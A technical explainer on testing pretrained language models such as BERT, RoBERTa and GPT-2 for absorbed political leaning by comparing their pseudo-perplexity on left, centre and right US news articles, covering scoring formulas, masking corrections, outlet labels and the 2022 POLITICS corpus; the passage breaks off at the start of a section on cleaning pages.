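# Testing pretrained language models for absorbed political ideology with pseudo-perplexity on partisan news

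## What the test measures

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Researchers can test one for political leaning by measuring how well it predicts the words in news articles from left, centre and right outlets, then checking whether it predicts one side's language better than another's. The test requires only the model, many articles and a rule for deciding which side each article belongs to, so researchers don't need to give the model a questionnaire or hold a conversation with it.

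Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, ran the test on 30,000 US news articles and found that centre and right articles scored lower than left ones, meaning they were easier to predict. The cause is still in dispute. The researchers suspected that Republicans talk more alike than Democrats do, but a model trained on more writing from one side than the other could show the same pattern.

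### How a model scores a text

Models process text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. Any word can be split into known tokens, if necessary into single letters, so a model can score a text full of names that never appeared in its training data.

The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model predicts tokens in a huge body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Nobody labels the text as true or false, or as left or right. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT trained on 17 gigabytes of text, GPT-2 on 40 and RoBERTa on 160. If a model fits one side's language better, it most plausibly learned to do so during pretraining.

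Those three models differ in which words they use to make a prediction. GPT-2, like the more recent Llama, is a left-to-right model, so in the sentence "The senator voted against the bill," it predicts "against" only from "The senator voted." BERT and RoBERTa are masked language models, trained to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so they also use "the bill."

Scoring is easiest to follow with a left-to-right model. Suppose one gives these probabilities to a three-token text, "Taxes will rise":

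| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| will | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| rise | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The probability of the whole text is the product of the three, 0.001. Products like this shrink towards zero as a text gets longer, so in practice one adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The log-probabilities here sum to −6.91, which is −2.30 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average with its sign reversed:

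$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right) = \exp(2.30) \approx 10$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ the probability of the token that actually occurred at position $i$. A perplexity of 10 means that the model did as well, on average, as if it had faced ten equally likely choices at every position. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* make the same point with a die: a model that rolls a fair die with one side for every word in its vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the number of sides, and a model that predicts everything with certainty has a perplexity of 1. Lower means easier to predict.

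If the last word is changed to "bite", and the model gives it a probability of only 0.004 after "Taxes will", the perplexity of "Taxes will bite" is 50. One unexpected word has this much effect only because the text is three tokens long. In an article of several hundred words, a single odd choice hardly changes the score, and a high score needs many tokens that are each somewhat less expected.

For masked models, the corresponding score is pseudo-perplexity, which Salazar and colleagues proposed as a substitute for perplexity. The test hides each token in turn and records the log-probability the model assigns to the correct one. The score is the exponential of the negative average of these log-probabilities.

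A toy language from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) can illustrate how the political test uses these scores. The language has three words: red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A second model, trained on text in which red was very common, gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Its perplexity is 1.89 on "red red red red blue" and about 6.6 on a text of four blues and a red. The political test replaces these two strings with partisan news, and the difference between the model's scores is a perplexity gap.

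Real text behaves the same way, though less neatly. Jurafsky and Martin compare simple word-sequence models trained on Shakespeare with models trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. Both corpora are English, yet the two sets of models generate sentences with almost nothing in common, and models trained on one corpus would be nearly useless for predicting the other. Left and right newspapers are much more alike, so the gaps between them should be smaller.

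The same textbook cautions that perplexities are comparable only between models that share a vocabulary. The political test therefore compares one model's scores on the two sides' articles and does not rank BERT against GPT-2. The textbook also cautions that test text must be absent from the training data, because a model gives artificially high probability to text it trained on. If one side's articles leaked into training and the other's did not, the leak alone could produce a gap between the two sides' scores.

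### Fit, opinion and treatment

People use "political bias" for at least three properties of a language model, and a perplexity gap measures only one of them.

The test measures fit, which Liu and colleagues describe as whether models "fit with languages used by a specific ideology". Lerner and Yvon (2026) go further in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, saying that a fair model should give equal probability to the texts of all political groups. That standard is debatable because it assumes the groups' texts are equally predictable to begin with.

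Most public discussion is about the opinions a model states when asked, which the pseudo-perplexity test does not measure. The usual instrument for stated opinions is a questionnaire such as the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions with four answer options each, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave it to eight models under 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other settings, and the models' positions changed with those choices.

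Unequal treatment is another distinct property, which researchers measure by giving a model two tasks that differ only in the people or groups involved and comparing the results. *Poli-Bias* (2026) uses pairs of international conflict scenarios that differ only in the country. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% of pairs. Every other model in the comparison stayed at or below 2.8%, except a larger one from the same family.

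A model that predicts one side's political writing well need not share that side's views or treat its supporters fairly. A campaign researcher who has spent years reading the other party's speeches can predict what its politicians will say without sharing any of their views, and may or may not treat the party's voters fairly. A model could also predict conservative editorials very well and still choose left-wing answers on a questionnaire. Whether these properties go together in practice has to be tested.

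Fit has the large practical advantage that it can be measured even for models that cannot answer questions. BERT learned to fill in blanks and has no ready way to write a reply. A base model, which has only been pretrained, can produce text, but it may just as well continue a questionnaire with more questions. Lerner and Yvon cite Labat and colleagues, who tried surveys on base models and found that the answers varied too much with the phrasing of the prompt to reveal a leaning. Only instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, answer with any regularity. But pretraining teaches all of these models to assign probabilities to tokens, so all of them can score an article.

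With this method, the researcher also doesn't have to decide how to word questions or what to do when a model declines to answer, but must choose which texts represent each side. Much of the result depends on that choice.

### How an article gets its side

Few studies of partisan news judge every article separately. It is less work to take an existing rating of a news organisation, called an outlet label, and apply it to everything the organisation publishes. Liu and colleagues took their outlet labels from two US rating firms, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media.

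AllSides rates outlets on a scale from −6 (farthest left) to +6 (farthest right) and divides the scale into five categories, with Center running from −0.99 to +0.99. The ratings come mainly from editorial reviews and blind surveys. In an editorial review, a panel of six or more people, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right, each read and score an outlet's reporting. In a blind survey, members of the public with known leanings rate the outlet's headlines and reports with the branding removed. In both, AllSides averages the scores within each political group and then across the groups, so that having more raters from the left or right does not skew the result. In February 2026, AllSides (2026) added a variant in which trained reviewers score a sample of articles independently, without the panel discussion.

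Ad Fontes bases an outlet's score on ratings of individual articles. *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (Otero, 2021) describes the version of the system closest in time to the 2022 study. At least three analysts, including one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning, rated each article on a scale from −42 to +42. A website needed at least 15 rated articles for a full rating, and the most popular sites had about 15 more rated every month. Analysts chose articles for their prominence on the page, and the formula gave extra weight to unreliable and strongly slanted ones, so an outlet's score could be further from the centre than the score of its typical article.

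Outside commentators quoted by the journalism institute Poynter (2021) praised both firms' stated methods. The ratings are careful judgements, but each is about an organisation in one country at one time. Ad Fontes defines its left-right axis by the policy positions of current US elected officials, so the axis moves when the parties move. Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* that, since March 2025, Ad Fontes has rated foreign outlets that cover their own country's affairs against that country's political spectrum. A "left" newspaper in Germany may therefore have little in common with a "left" newspaper in the United States. AllSides states that its ratings "are not 'accurate' and never can be", because bias is largely subjective.

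AllSides also changes its ratings over time. Between 2017 and 2022 it moved CNN's online news from Center to Lean Left and then to Left. Liu and colleagues collected articles published from January 2000 to June 2021 and gave each outlet a single label for the whole period, so a CNN story from 2017 counts as left in their data, although AllSides still rated CNN Center when the shift began that year. The Associated Press's rating matters more because the agency supplied about 279,000 of the roughly 772,000 centre articles in their balanced corpus. AllSides moved it to Lean Left in 2022, so repeating the study with the newer rating would mean moving more than a third of the centre articles to the left.

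AllSides also warns that "centre" does not mean neutral, since an outlet can earn a Center rating by leaning left and right equally at different times. In the Ad Fontes system, an article can land in the middle because it argues for centrist politics, balances two partisan views, or takes no discernible position. Articles labelled centre may therefore include a lot of plain factual reporting, which could be easy to predict for reasons of style that have little to do with ideology.

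The alternative is to label each article on its own. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) assembled 34,737 articles with article-level labels from AllSides, covering 73 outlets and 109 topics. Of these, 12,003 are labelled left, 9,743 centre and 12,991 right. Because AllSides picks articles from all sides on each topic, the collection is fairly well balanced by subject. The article labels can also be checked directly against outlet labels, and only 1,080 (3.11%) differ.

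The figure gives some support to labelling articles by their outlet, but it may overstate how well that works. Baly and colleagues credit the article labels to procedures such as blind surveys and editorial reviews, which AllSides describes as ways of rating whole outlets, so the two sets of labels may not be independent. AllSides had also selected the articles to represent a side on a political topic, and an outlet's full output is likely to be more mixed. There is some evidence that the extra noise matters. Baly and colleagues recount a 2019 competition to detect extremely partisan news, in which entrants had 754,000 articles with labels projected from outlets and 1,273 labelled by hand. All the top systems did best when they ignored the large set and trained on the small one.

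Even an accurate outlet label ties ideology to house style. Baly and colleagues worried that a program trained to recognise left and right articles would learn to recognise the newspapers instead. They removed the names of authors and outlets, then tested on 1,200 articles from 12 outlets absent from the training data, and found that ordinary classifiers did badly. The same confusion can enter a perplexity test through its averages, even though the test does not train a classifier. Liu and colleagues had five left outlets, three centre and three right. With so few on each side, the habits of one large newsroom can look like a property of the left or the right.

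## Computing pseudo-perplexity for a news article

Once every article has a side, the researcher needs a score for each one. With a masked model, the calculation is a loop over the article's tokens:

1. Split the article into tokens with the model's own tokeniser, and add the start and end markers that the model expects.
2. Replace one token with the model's mask symbol and leave all the others in place.
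3. Run the model and record the log-probability it gives to the true token.
4. Restore the token, move to the next one, and repeat until every token has had its turn.
5. Add up the log-probabilities. The sum is the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL).
6. Divide the PLL by the number of tokens scored, reverse the sign and take the exponential. The result is the pseudo-perplexity.

Salazar and colleagues neither score the start and end markers nor count them as tokens. In their notation, $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ of a text $W$, and $W_{\setminus t}$ is the same text with that token hidden:

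$$\text{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{|W|} \log P_{\text{MLM}}(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

$$\text{PPPL}(\mathbb{W}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{W \in \mathbb{W}} \text{PLL}(W)\right)$$

The second formula gives the pseudo-perplexity of a collection $\mathbb{W}$ of $N$ tokens, which can be a single article. If a 500-token article has a PLL of −750, its average loss (the negative log-probability per token) is 1.5, and its pseudo-perplexity is exp(1.5), or about 4.5.

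Because the formula pools all the tokens, a 2,000-token feature counts for ten times as much as a 200-token brief. Averaging the articles' losses before exponentiating gives every article equal weight and yields the geometric mean of their pseudo-perplexities. Averaging the pseudo-perplexities directly is riskier because exponentiation magnifies high losses. For example, two articles with average losses of 1 and 3 have pseudo-perplexities of 2.7 and 20.1, which have an ordinary mean of 11.4 and a geometric mean of 7.4. For this reason, *CardioLM* (Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues, 2026), which used pseudo-perplexity to test medical language models on clinical documents, reported the geometric mean and the median but not the ordinary mean.

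Formatting also affects the score. Salazar and colleagues scored speech transcripts that had no capitals and found a pseudo-perplexity of 24.18 per word for a version of BERT trained on text with capitals, compared with 17.49 for a version of the same size trained on lower-case text. Articles from every outlet therefore need the same cleaning. Otherwise, an outlet whose headlines are in capitals could score worse for reasons unrelated to politics.

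The statistician Julian Besag introduced pseudolikelihood, the idea behind PLL, in the 1970s for data in which each observation depends on its neighbours. Computing an exact probability for such data often requires summing over every possible arrangement. Texts of 500 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000 have 30,000<sup>500</sup> possible arrangements. Besag instead multiplied the probabilities of the individual observations, each given all the others, which avoids this sum. Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, argued that training BERT to fill in blanks amounts to raising the pseudo-log-likelihood of its training text. They also suggested ranking sentences by a related sum, but did not test it. Salazar and colleagues then tested PLL in speech recognition and translation.

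### What happens to names and slogans

Pseudo-perplexity is usually much lower than perplexity, because a masked model can use the words on both sides of the blank. Salazar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the two-word text "San Francisco", scored by GPT-2 and RoBERTa:

| | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "San" | −7.749 | −0.006 |
| Log-probability of "Francisco" | −0.944 | −1.000 |
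| Sum | −8.693 | −1.006 |
| Perplexity or pseudo-perplexity | 77 | 1.65 |

The models give "Francisco" similar probabilities, 39% and 37%. Almost all of the difference in their scores comes from "San". GPT-2 predicts it with no preceding text and gives it a probability of about 0.04%, while RoBERTa predicts it with "Francisco" already in place and gives it 99.4%. PLL therefore measures how well the words of a phrase fit together, but is a poor measure of how likely the phrase is to appear.

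Political writing is full of phrases in which any one hidden word is easy to recover from the rest, such as "Make America Great Again", "Black Lives Matter" and "Affordable Care Act". Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, found the same effect when they had BERT rewrite sentences one token at a time. Once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", BERT was unlikely to change any of the three words.

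Set phrases lower an article's pseudo-perplexity whatever their politics. Suppose the tokens of a 500-token article have an average loss of 1.5, and the writer replaces 20 of them with slogans whose tokens have almost no loss. The average loss falls to 1.44 and the pseudo-perplexity falls from 4.48 to 4.22, a drop of 6%. A political side that uses more slogans could therefore look about that much easier to predict, even if the model could not predict which slogan would come up.

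Pseudo-perplexity mostly misses the choice between one long slogan and another, but it can reflect the choice of a single word, such as "death tax" instead of "estate tax". Hiding "death" leaves "tax" visible, and the model must still divide its probability among "death", "estate", "income" and other candidates. A model trained mostly on articles that use "estate tax" would give "death" a low probability.

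Repeated passages cause a similar problem. If a web page prints the same 250-token statement twice, a masked model that can copy text will predict each hidden token from the other occurrence, and the pseudo-perplexity will approach 1. A left-to-right model can copy only the second occurrence, so its average loss falls by about half. Pull quotes and captions that repeat the text should therefore be removed before scoring.

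### Scoring a sample of tokens

The full loop requires one pass through the model for each token, so a 500-token article takes 500 passes, and 30,000 such articles take 15 million. A computer can run many of these passes in parallel, but the total computation stays the same.

The usual way to save work is to hide a random sample of the tokens, still one at a time. Wang and Cho give the approximation:

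$$\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t=1}^{|W|} \log P(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t}) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(w_{t_k} \mid W_{\setminus t_k})$$

where $t_1$ to $t_K$ are randomly chosen positions. With $K = 200$, the number Liu and colleagues used in the 2022 study, the article takes 200 passes instead of 500. Random positions work well with masked models because position has little effect on the loss. Salazar and colleagues found that BERT's average loss was roughly flat along a sentence, apart from spikes at the ends, whereas GPT-2's fell as the preceding text grew longer.

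The precision of the estimate depends on how much the loss varies from token to token. It can vary a great deal: "America" after "the United States of" adds almost nothing, while an unexpected adjective may have a loss of 8. For illustration, take a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of an average over 200 tokens from a 500-token article is then

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{200}} \times \sqrt{\frac{500-200}{500-1}} \approx 0.11$$

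The second factor makes the error smaller because the sample covers 200 of the article's 500 tokens. If the average loss over all 500 tokens is 1.5, about 95% of samples will average between 1.28 and 1.72. That range corresponds to a pseudo-perplexity of 3.6 to 5.6, which is too imprecise for ranking two individual articles.

Most of these errors cancel over 10,000 articles, and the standard error from sampling tokens falls to 0.0011, or about 0.005 on a pseudo-perplexity of 4.5. Differences between articles matter more. If the articles' average losses over all 500 tokens have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the overall average is 0.0041 with 200 tokens per article and 0.0040 with all 500. It would therefore be better to run the extra passes on more articles. This calculation assumes the articles are independent, though, and ten newspapers printing the same agency report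 add little more information than one.

Using identical masks for two models avoids some of the noise in comparing them, because both are scored on the same tokens, easy or difficult. *Domain adaptation of Russian ModernBERT for long legal documents* (2026) does this, averaging the losses within each fragment of text, then across fragments and five sets of masks. The same approach would suit a political test that compares one model before and after continued pretraining on partisan news.

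A faster method hides many tokens in one pass. In *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026) hid 15% of the tokens at random and averaged the loss over three passes, which would give 225 predictions for a 500-token article. However, this measures something different from PLL. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) explains that multiplying the resulting probabilities treats the hidden tokens as independent of each other, given the visible text. If "San" and "Francisco" are both hidden, neither can help the model predict the other. Scores from this method will tend to be higher than true pseudo-perplexities, so the two should not be compared.

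Salazar and colleagues tried a different shortcut, training BERT to estimate its own PLL in a single pass without masking any tokens. When they used the estimates to choose between candidate transcripts in speech recognition, the word error rate was 4.61%, compared with 4.37% for the full calculation. That loss is small for speech recognition, but the shortcut is riskier for a political test. The estimates could be less accurate for one side's articles than for the other's, and the difference would look like a perplexity gap.

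### Articles longer than the model's window

BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens at a time, two of which are the start and end markers. The simplest way to score a longer article is to keep the first 510 tokens and discard the rest. This usually keeps the main facts and drops background and reactions, where the two sides' language may differ more. Cutting the article into separate blocks keeps all the text, but a token at the edge of a block has context on only one side.

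Overlapping windows, which Danu and colleagues used for long clinical documents, reduce this problem. For a 1,000-token article, three windows could cover tokens 1–510, 246–755 and 491–1,000. If the first window supplies the scores for tokens 1–378, the second for 379–623 and the third for the rest, each token is scored once. Except near the article's beginning and end, each token also has at least 130 others on each side in the window that scores it.

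The window length must be the same for both sides. According to *Domain adaptation of Russian ModernBERT for long legal documents*, changing it alters both the available context and the tokens scored. Even with a fixed window, article length can distort the results, because a token in a 150-token brief has only 149 others to help predict it, while one in a long feature may have 509. If one side publishes longer articles, its score may be lower for that reason alone. The same problem affects comparisons of party texts.

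Newer masked models make cutting articles mostly unnecessary. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, which accepts 8,192 tokens, enough for almost any news article. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) uses English and French models of this design with about 150 million and 350 million parameters. If a ModernBERT test found a different perplexity gap from an older BERT test, either the longer context or the newer training data might be responsible. Scoring the same articles again with a 510-token window would help separate the two.

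### Words that take several tokens

The original procedure can give rare words scores that are too good. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, demonstrate this with "souvenir", which BERT's tokeniser splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". Hiding only "so" leaves "uven" and "ir" visible, and few words end that way. Each piece is easy to predict from the other two, so the word gets a far better score than it should, even if it is surprising in its sentence.

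They compared three ways of hiding the pieces:

| Piece to predict | Original PLL hides | Left-to-right within the word hides | Whole-word masking hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | so | so, uven, ir | so, uven, ir |
| uven | uven | uven, ir | so, uven, ir |
| ir | ir | ir | so, uven, ir |

In all three, the rest of the sentence stays visible. Kauf and Ivanova recommend masking left to right within the word, which they write as

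$$\text{PLL}_{\text{l2r}}(S)=\sum_{w=1}^{|S|}\sum_{t=1}^{|w|}\log P_{\text{MLM}}\left(s_{w_t}\mid S_{\setminus s_{w_{t'\ge t}}}\right)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of words in the text, $|w|$ the number of tokens in word $w$, and $s_{w_t}$ the word's $t$-th token. The subscript after the bar means that this token and all later ones in the same word are hidden. For "souvenir", the model predicts "so" without the rest of the word, then "uven" given "so", and then "ir" given both. Whole-word masking makes the last two predictions unreasonably hard, since the model must, for example, predict "ir" without seeing "souven".

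As evidence for the recommendation, Kauf and Ivanova checked each method against three expectations: longer sentences should have lower total log-probabilities, common words should score better than rare ones, and BERT's scores should rise and fall with GPT-2's. On a set of short, simple sentences, the original method tended to give longer sentences higher total log-probabilities and did poorly on the other two checks. Left-to-right masking within words did best on all three. The differences were smaller on two larger and more varied collections, where BERT's tokeniser split only 8% of words, compared with 19.6% in the short sentences.

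The choice also changes results on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model succeeds on a pair when it gives the acceptable sentence the better score.

| Model | Original PLL | Left-to-right within the word | Whole word |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 84.2% | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| BERT (large) | 84.8% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| RoBERTa (base) | 85.4% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
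| RoBERTa (large) | 86.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |

The gain is only about one percentage point or less because the two sentences in a BLiMP pair are nearly identical, so most of the inflation cancels. News articles from different outlets are not matched this way, so the inflation may not cancel between them. The closest evidence on full documents is from cardiology, where Danu and colleagues scored the same texts with the original masking and with Kauf and Ivanova's corrected version. For an English model without specialist cardiology training, the median pseudo-perplexity on medical terms was 2.43 with the original method and 12.77 with the corrected one. On whole documents, the figures were 16.13 and 29.76.

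Some of that difference may come from other details, because the researchers used two separately written programs. A Spanish model's whole-document median was higher with the original masking, 33.72 against 27.92. Hiding more of a word should make it harder to predict on average, so the reversal probably has a cause other than masking. In most languages, both methods showed lower scores after continued pretraining on medical text. The original masking may therefore still show the direction of a large effect correctly, even when it gets the size wrong.

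In political news, the original masking is most likely to overestimate the probability of names of people and organisations that the tokeniser splits. Suppose a 500-token article names ten little-known officials once each, and each surname takes four tokens. If the model gives each surname a probability of one in a thousand, each should contribute a loss of 6.9. With the original masking, each piece might have a probability of 0.95, so the surname would contribute only 0.2. An article with a corrected pseudo-perplexity of 4.5 would then score 3.9. The original masking does not lower the loss for a familiar name that fits in one token, so articles from the side that mentions more obscure people would look easier to predict. The effect is largest for names that occur only once, since a model can copy a repeated name from elsewhere in the article whichever pieces are hidden.

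Scoring political names separately would show how much they affect an article's pseudo-perplexity. Danu and colleagues scored medical terms separately because ordinary words would otherwise dominate the average. They used a program to find the terms and kept the full document as context.

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes the original method as still the standard way of scoring masked models in the evaluation software of BabyLM, a project on training models with little text. The paper's own masked model can instead compute the probability of a hidden word as a whole. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) hides either the target token alone or the target token and the five after it, and keeps whichever gives the better result on each task. Researchers running a political test should choose one method beforehand, since choosing after seeing the results could create or hide a gap.

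Kauf and Ivanova's correction leaves some problems unsolved. The number of mask symbols still reveals how many tokens a word contains, which narrows the possibilities. A word with many synonyms also gets a lower probability than one with few, because the model divides probability among the alternatives. If one side uses several terms for a group of people and the other uses only one, the first side's articles will be harder to predict.

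### Normalising by word or character

To compare models with different vocabularies, Salazar and colleagues suggest dividing the PLL by the number of words instead of tokens. Naseer and colleagues make the same adjustment by multiplying the average loss per token by the average number of tokens per word:

$$\text{pseudo-perplexity per word} = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{PLL}}{N_{\text{words}}}\right) = \exp\left(\text{loss per token} \times \frac{N_{\text{tokens}}}{N_{\text{words}}}\right)$$

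Even with a single model, the choice of normalisation can affect the comparison between sides. For example, articles from both sides might have an average loss of 1.8 per word. If one side's words average 1.2 tokens, its loss per token is 1.5 and its pseudo-perplexity is 4.5. If the other side uses more unusual names and averages 1.35 tokens per word, its loss per token is 1.33 and its pseudo-perplexity is 3.8. This 15% gap comes entirely from the difference in tokens per word, because both sides have a pseudo-perplexity of 6.0 when the loss is averaged over words.

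Characters are a better unit for languages that do not put spaces between words, or that join several words into one, as German does. Dividing the negative PLL by the number of characters gives the loss per character. An article with a PLL of −750 and 2,400 characters has a loss of 0.31 per character with natural logarithms, or 0.45 bits with base-2 logarithms.

Neither unit fixes the "souvenir" problem. Dividing by the number of words changes only the denominator, and the original masking has already made the total loss too small. A researcher who expects many split names needs to correct both the masking and the denominator. Normalisation also cannot remove differences in how well two models were trained, so even a fair per-word comparison may mainly show which model is better overall.

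### Whether the predictions form one distribution

Multiplying a left-to-right model's token predictions gives a probability for the text, but it is less clear what the product means for a masked model. Wang and Cho originally argued that BERT was a Markov random field, a model that gives each text a score and divides it by the sum of the scores of all possible texts to get a probability. If so, BERT's predictions for single tokens would all follow from one distribution over whole texts.

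The argument in *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak* contained a mistake, which Cho later corrected. A text's score combines one term per token, and the proof assumed that changing a token affected only that token's term. But each token is also part of the input for predicting all the others, so changing it can change every term. BERT gives a valid distribution over one hidden token, but there may be no distribution over whole texts that agrees with all of these predictions.

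*CONTESTS* (2024) illustrates such a disagreement with two-word texts in which each word is either "yes" or "no". Suppose a model gives the second word a probability of 0.9 of being "yes", and the first word a probability of 0.9 of being "yes" when the second is. The probability of "yes yes" is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the same model also gives the first word a probability of 0.1 of being "yes", and the second a probability of 0.1 when the first is, then starting from the first word gives the same text a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) attributes the problem to the number of predictions each kind of model supplies. A left-to-right model supplies exactly enough to determine one distribution over texts, while a masked model can supply many more, and its training does not make them consistent.

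Yamakoshi and colleagues cite two studies, from 2000 and 2007, which found that such contradictions tend to be negligible in practice, especially with large datasets. Both studies were published long before BERT, so they are only weak evidence about it.

The objection mainly limits how researchers can describe the result of the political test. Each term of the PLL still measures how well the model predicted a token from the actual text around it, and researchers can compare averages of those terms. A lower pseudo-perplexity on one side's articles therefore supports the claim that the model fills in blanks better in those articles, but it doesn't show that the model gives them a higher probability as whole texts.

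Pseudo-perplexity would differ from ordinary perplexity even for a perfectly consistent masked model. In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) generated artificial English-like text from a grammar with known probabilities, which let them calculate the lowest possible score. On the same text source, it was 63.9 for masked prediction and 183.1 for left-to-right prediction. The best masked model they trained scored 71.1, or 11% above its limit. The best left-to-right model scored 192.8, or 5% above its limit, so it matched the true probabilities more closely despite its higher score.

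### When to use a left-to-right model

Pseudo-perplexity is the natural measure when the goal is to test BERT or RoBERTa, perhaps because a newsroom uses one of them to sort articles. It is also necessary for repeating the 2022 test. If the choice of model is open, a left-to-right model has several advantages. It scores a 500-token article in one pass, and its scores correspond to the probability of the text. It predicts the first piece of a name without access to the later pieces, and the opening words of a slogan without access to the rest, so the slogan has its full effect on the score. Most of the large models that people now talk to are also left-to-right.

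Left-to-right scoring tends to give short articles higher perplexity because the first tokens, which have little context and therefore high losses, make up a larger share of the text. Comparing articles of similar length, or scoring only the tokens after a fixed starting point, reduces the problem.

Comparing pseudo-perplexity from a masked model with ordinary perplexity from a left-to-right model can show whether a gap between left- and right-leaning articles depends on the scoring method. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides five suitable pairs of models, ranging from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair has one masked and one left-to-right model, trained on the same data with the same recipe. If right-leaning articles scored lower with only the masked model of a pair, differences in training data could not explain the result. The first things to check would be set phrases, names split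 into several tokens, and repeated passages.

The distinction between the two kinds of model has also become less sharp. Masked diffusion models, such as LLaDA, generate text by starting with only mask symbols and filling them in over many steps. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) showed how to calculate exact probabilities for these models when a fixed rule determines which position to fill next, for example the one where the model is most confident. At each position selected by the rule, the calculation records the log-probability of the true token, then reveals that token before continuing. On the AG News collection, LLaDA's perplexity was 78.91 by this method, while the older method gave only an upper bound of 85.17. Llama 3, a left-to-right model of similar size, scored 41.29.

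This method computes one coherent probability for an article under a masked diffusion model, so a political test of such a model does not need pseudo-perplexity. The method would probably work badly for BERT, which was trained with only a small share of the tokens hidden at a time. When Kauf and Ivanova tried something similar, hiding every token from the target to the end of the sentence, the smaller BERT model's BLiMP score fell from 84.2% to 58.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

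## Choosing the articles and running the test: the 2022 study

Liu and colleagues built POLITICS, a language model for political scientists that could learn from a modest number of labelled examples to recognise a text's ideology or its writer's stance on a person or policy. They published the paper in July 2022 in the findings volume of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. One paragraph near the end describes the perplexity test, which they used to check whether training on partisan news had fitted the model to one side's language. They had therefore made most of the choices that affect the test, including the outlets and the cleaning rules, with training in mind.

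### The outlets

The 2022 study drew its articles from 11 popular US outlets, ranging from far left to far right. The articles came from pages these outlets had published between January 2000 and June 2021, collected from two public web archives, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. After cleaning, the collection, named BIGNEWS, contained 3,689,229 articles on US politics.

Almost half of it came from the left. The five left outlets supplied 1,812,627 articles (49%), the three right outlets 1,079,136 (29%) and the three centre outlets 797,466 (22%). To stop some outlets from dominating the training, the researchers discarded articles until the sides were nearly equal. They kept about 43% of the articles from each left outlet, 72% from each right outlet and 96% to 98% from each centre outlet. The balanced corpus has 2,331,552 articles:

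| Outlet | Label | Articles before balancing | Articles after balancing | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Kos | Left | 235,244 | 100,828 | 738.7 |
| HuffPost | Left | 560,581 | 241,417 | 729.9 |
| CNN | Left | 152,579 | 64,988 | 655.7 |
| The Washington Post | Left | 461,032 | 198,529 | 803.2 |
| The New York Times | Left | 403,191 | 173,737 | 599.4 |
| USA Today | Centre | 174,525 | 170,737 | 691.7 |
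| Associated Press | Centre | 285,685 | 279,312 | 572.3 |
| The Hill | Centre | 337,256 | 322,145 | 426.3 |
| The Washington Times | Right | 336,056 | 243,181 | 522.7 |
| Fox News | Right | 457,550 | 330,166 | 773.5 |
| Breitbart | Right | 285,530 | 206,512 | 483.5 |

The left now has 779,499 articles, the centre 772,194 and the right 779,859. Within each group, the number of articles still varies widely by outlet. Fox News supplies 42% of the right's articles and The Hill 42% of the centre's, while CNN supplies only 8% of the left's.

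The sides are also unequal in words, because left articles are longer. Multiplying the counts by the mean lengths gives about 557 million words for the left, 482 million for the right and 415 million for the centre. The difference probably mattered little when the researchers trained the models to fill in blanks, because they cut every article to 512 tokens. English news averages roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so 512 tokens hold about 390 words, less than the mean article length at every outlet.

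Reducing the ratings to three labels puts Daily Kos, a progressive blog, in the same category as CNN. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) uses the same three classes but calls them a simplification, because left and right each run from moderate to extreme, and one text can support both sides on different subjects. Reporting perplexity separately for each of the 11 outlets would avoid some of this problem.

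The mix of outlets also changes over time. Liu and colleagues place Daily Kos furthest left and Breitbart furthest right, but the corpus includes articles from those two sites only from January 2009 on. Before then, the left-leaning articles come from HuffPost, CNN and two large newspapers, and the right-leaning ones from Fox News and The Washington Times. Some dates must be wrong, since the earliest HuffPost article is dated November 2000 and the site launched in 2005. Anyone splitting the corpus by year to see when a gap appeared would need to check the dates first and compare only outlets present throughout.

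### Cleaning the pages

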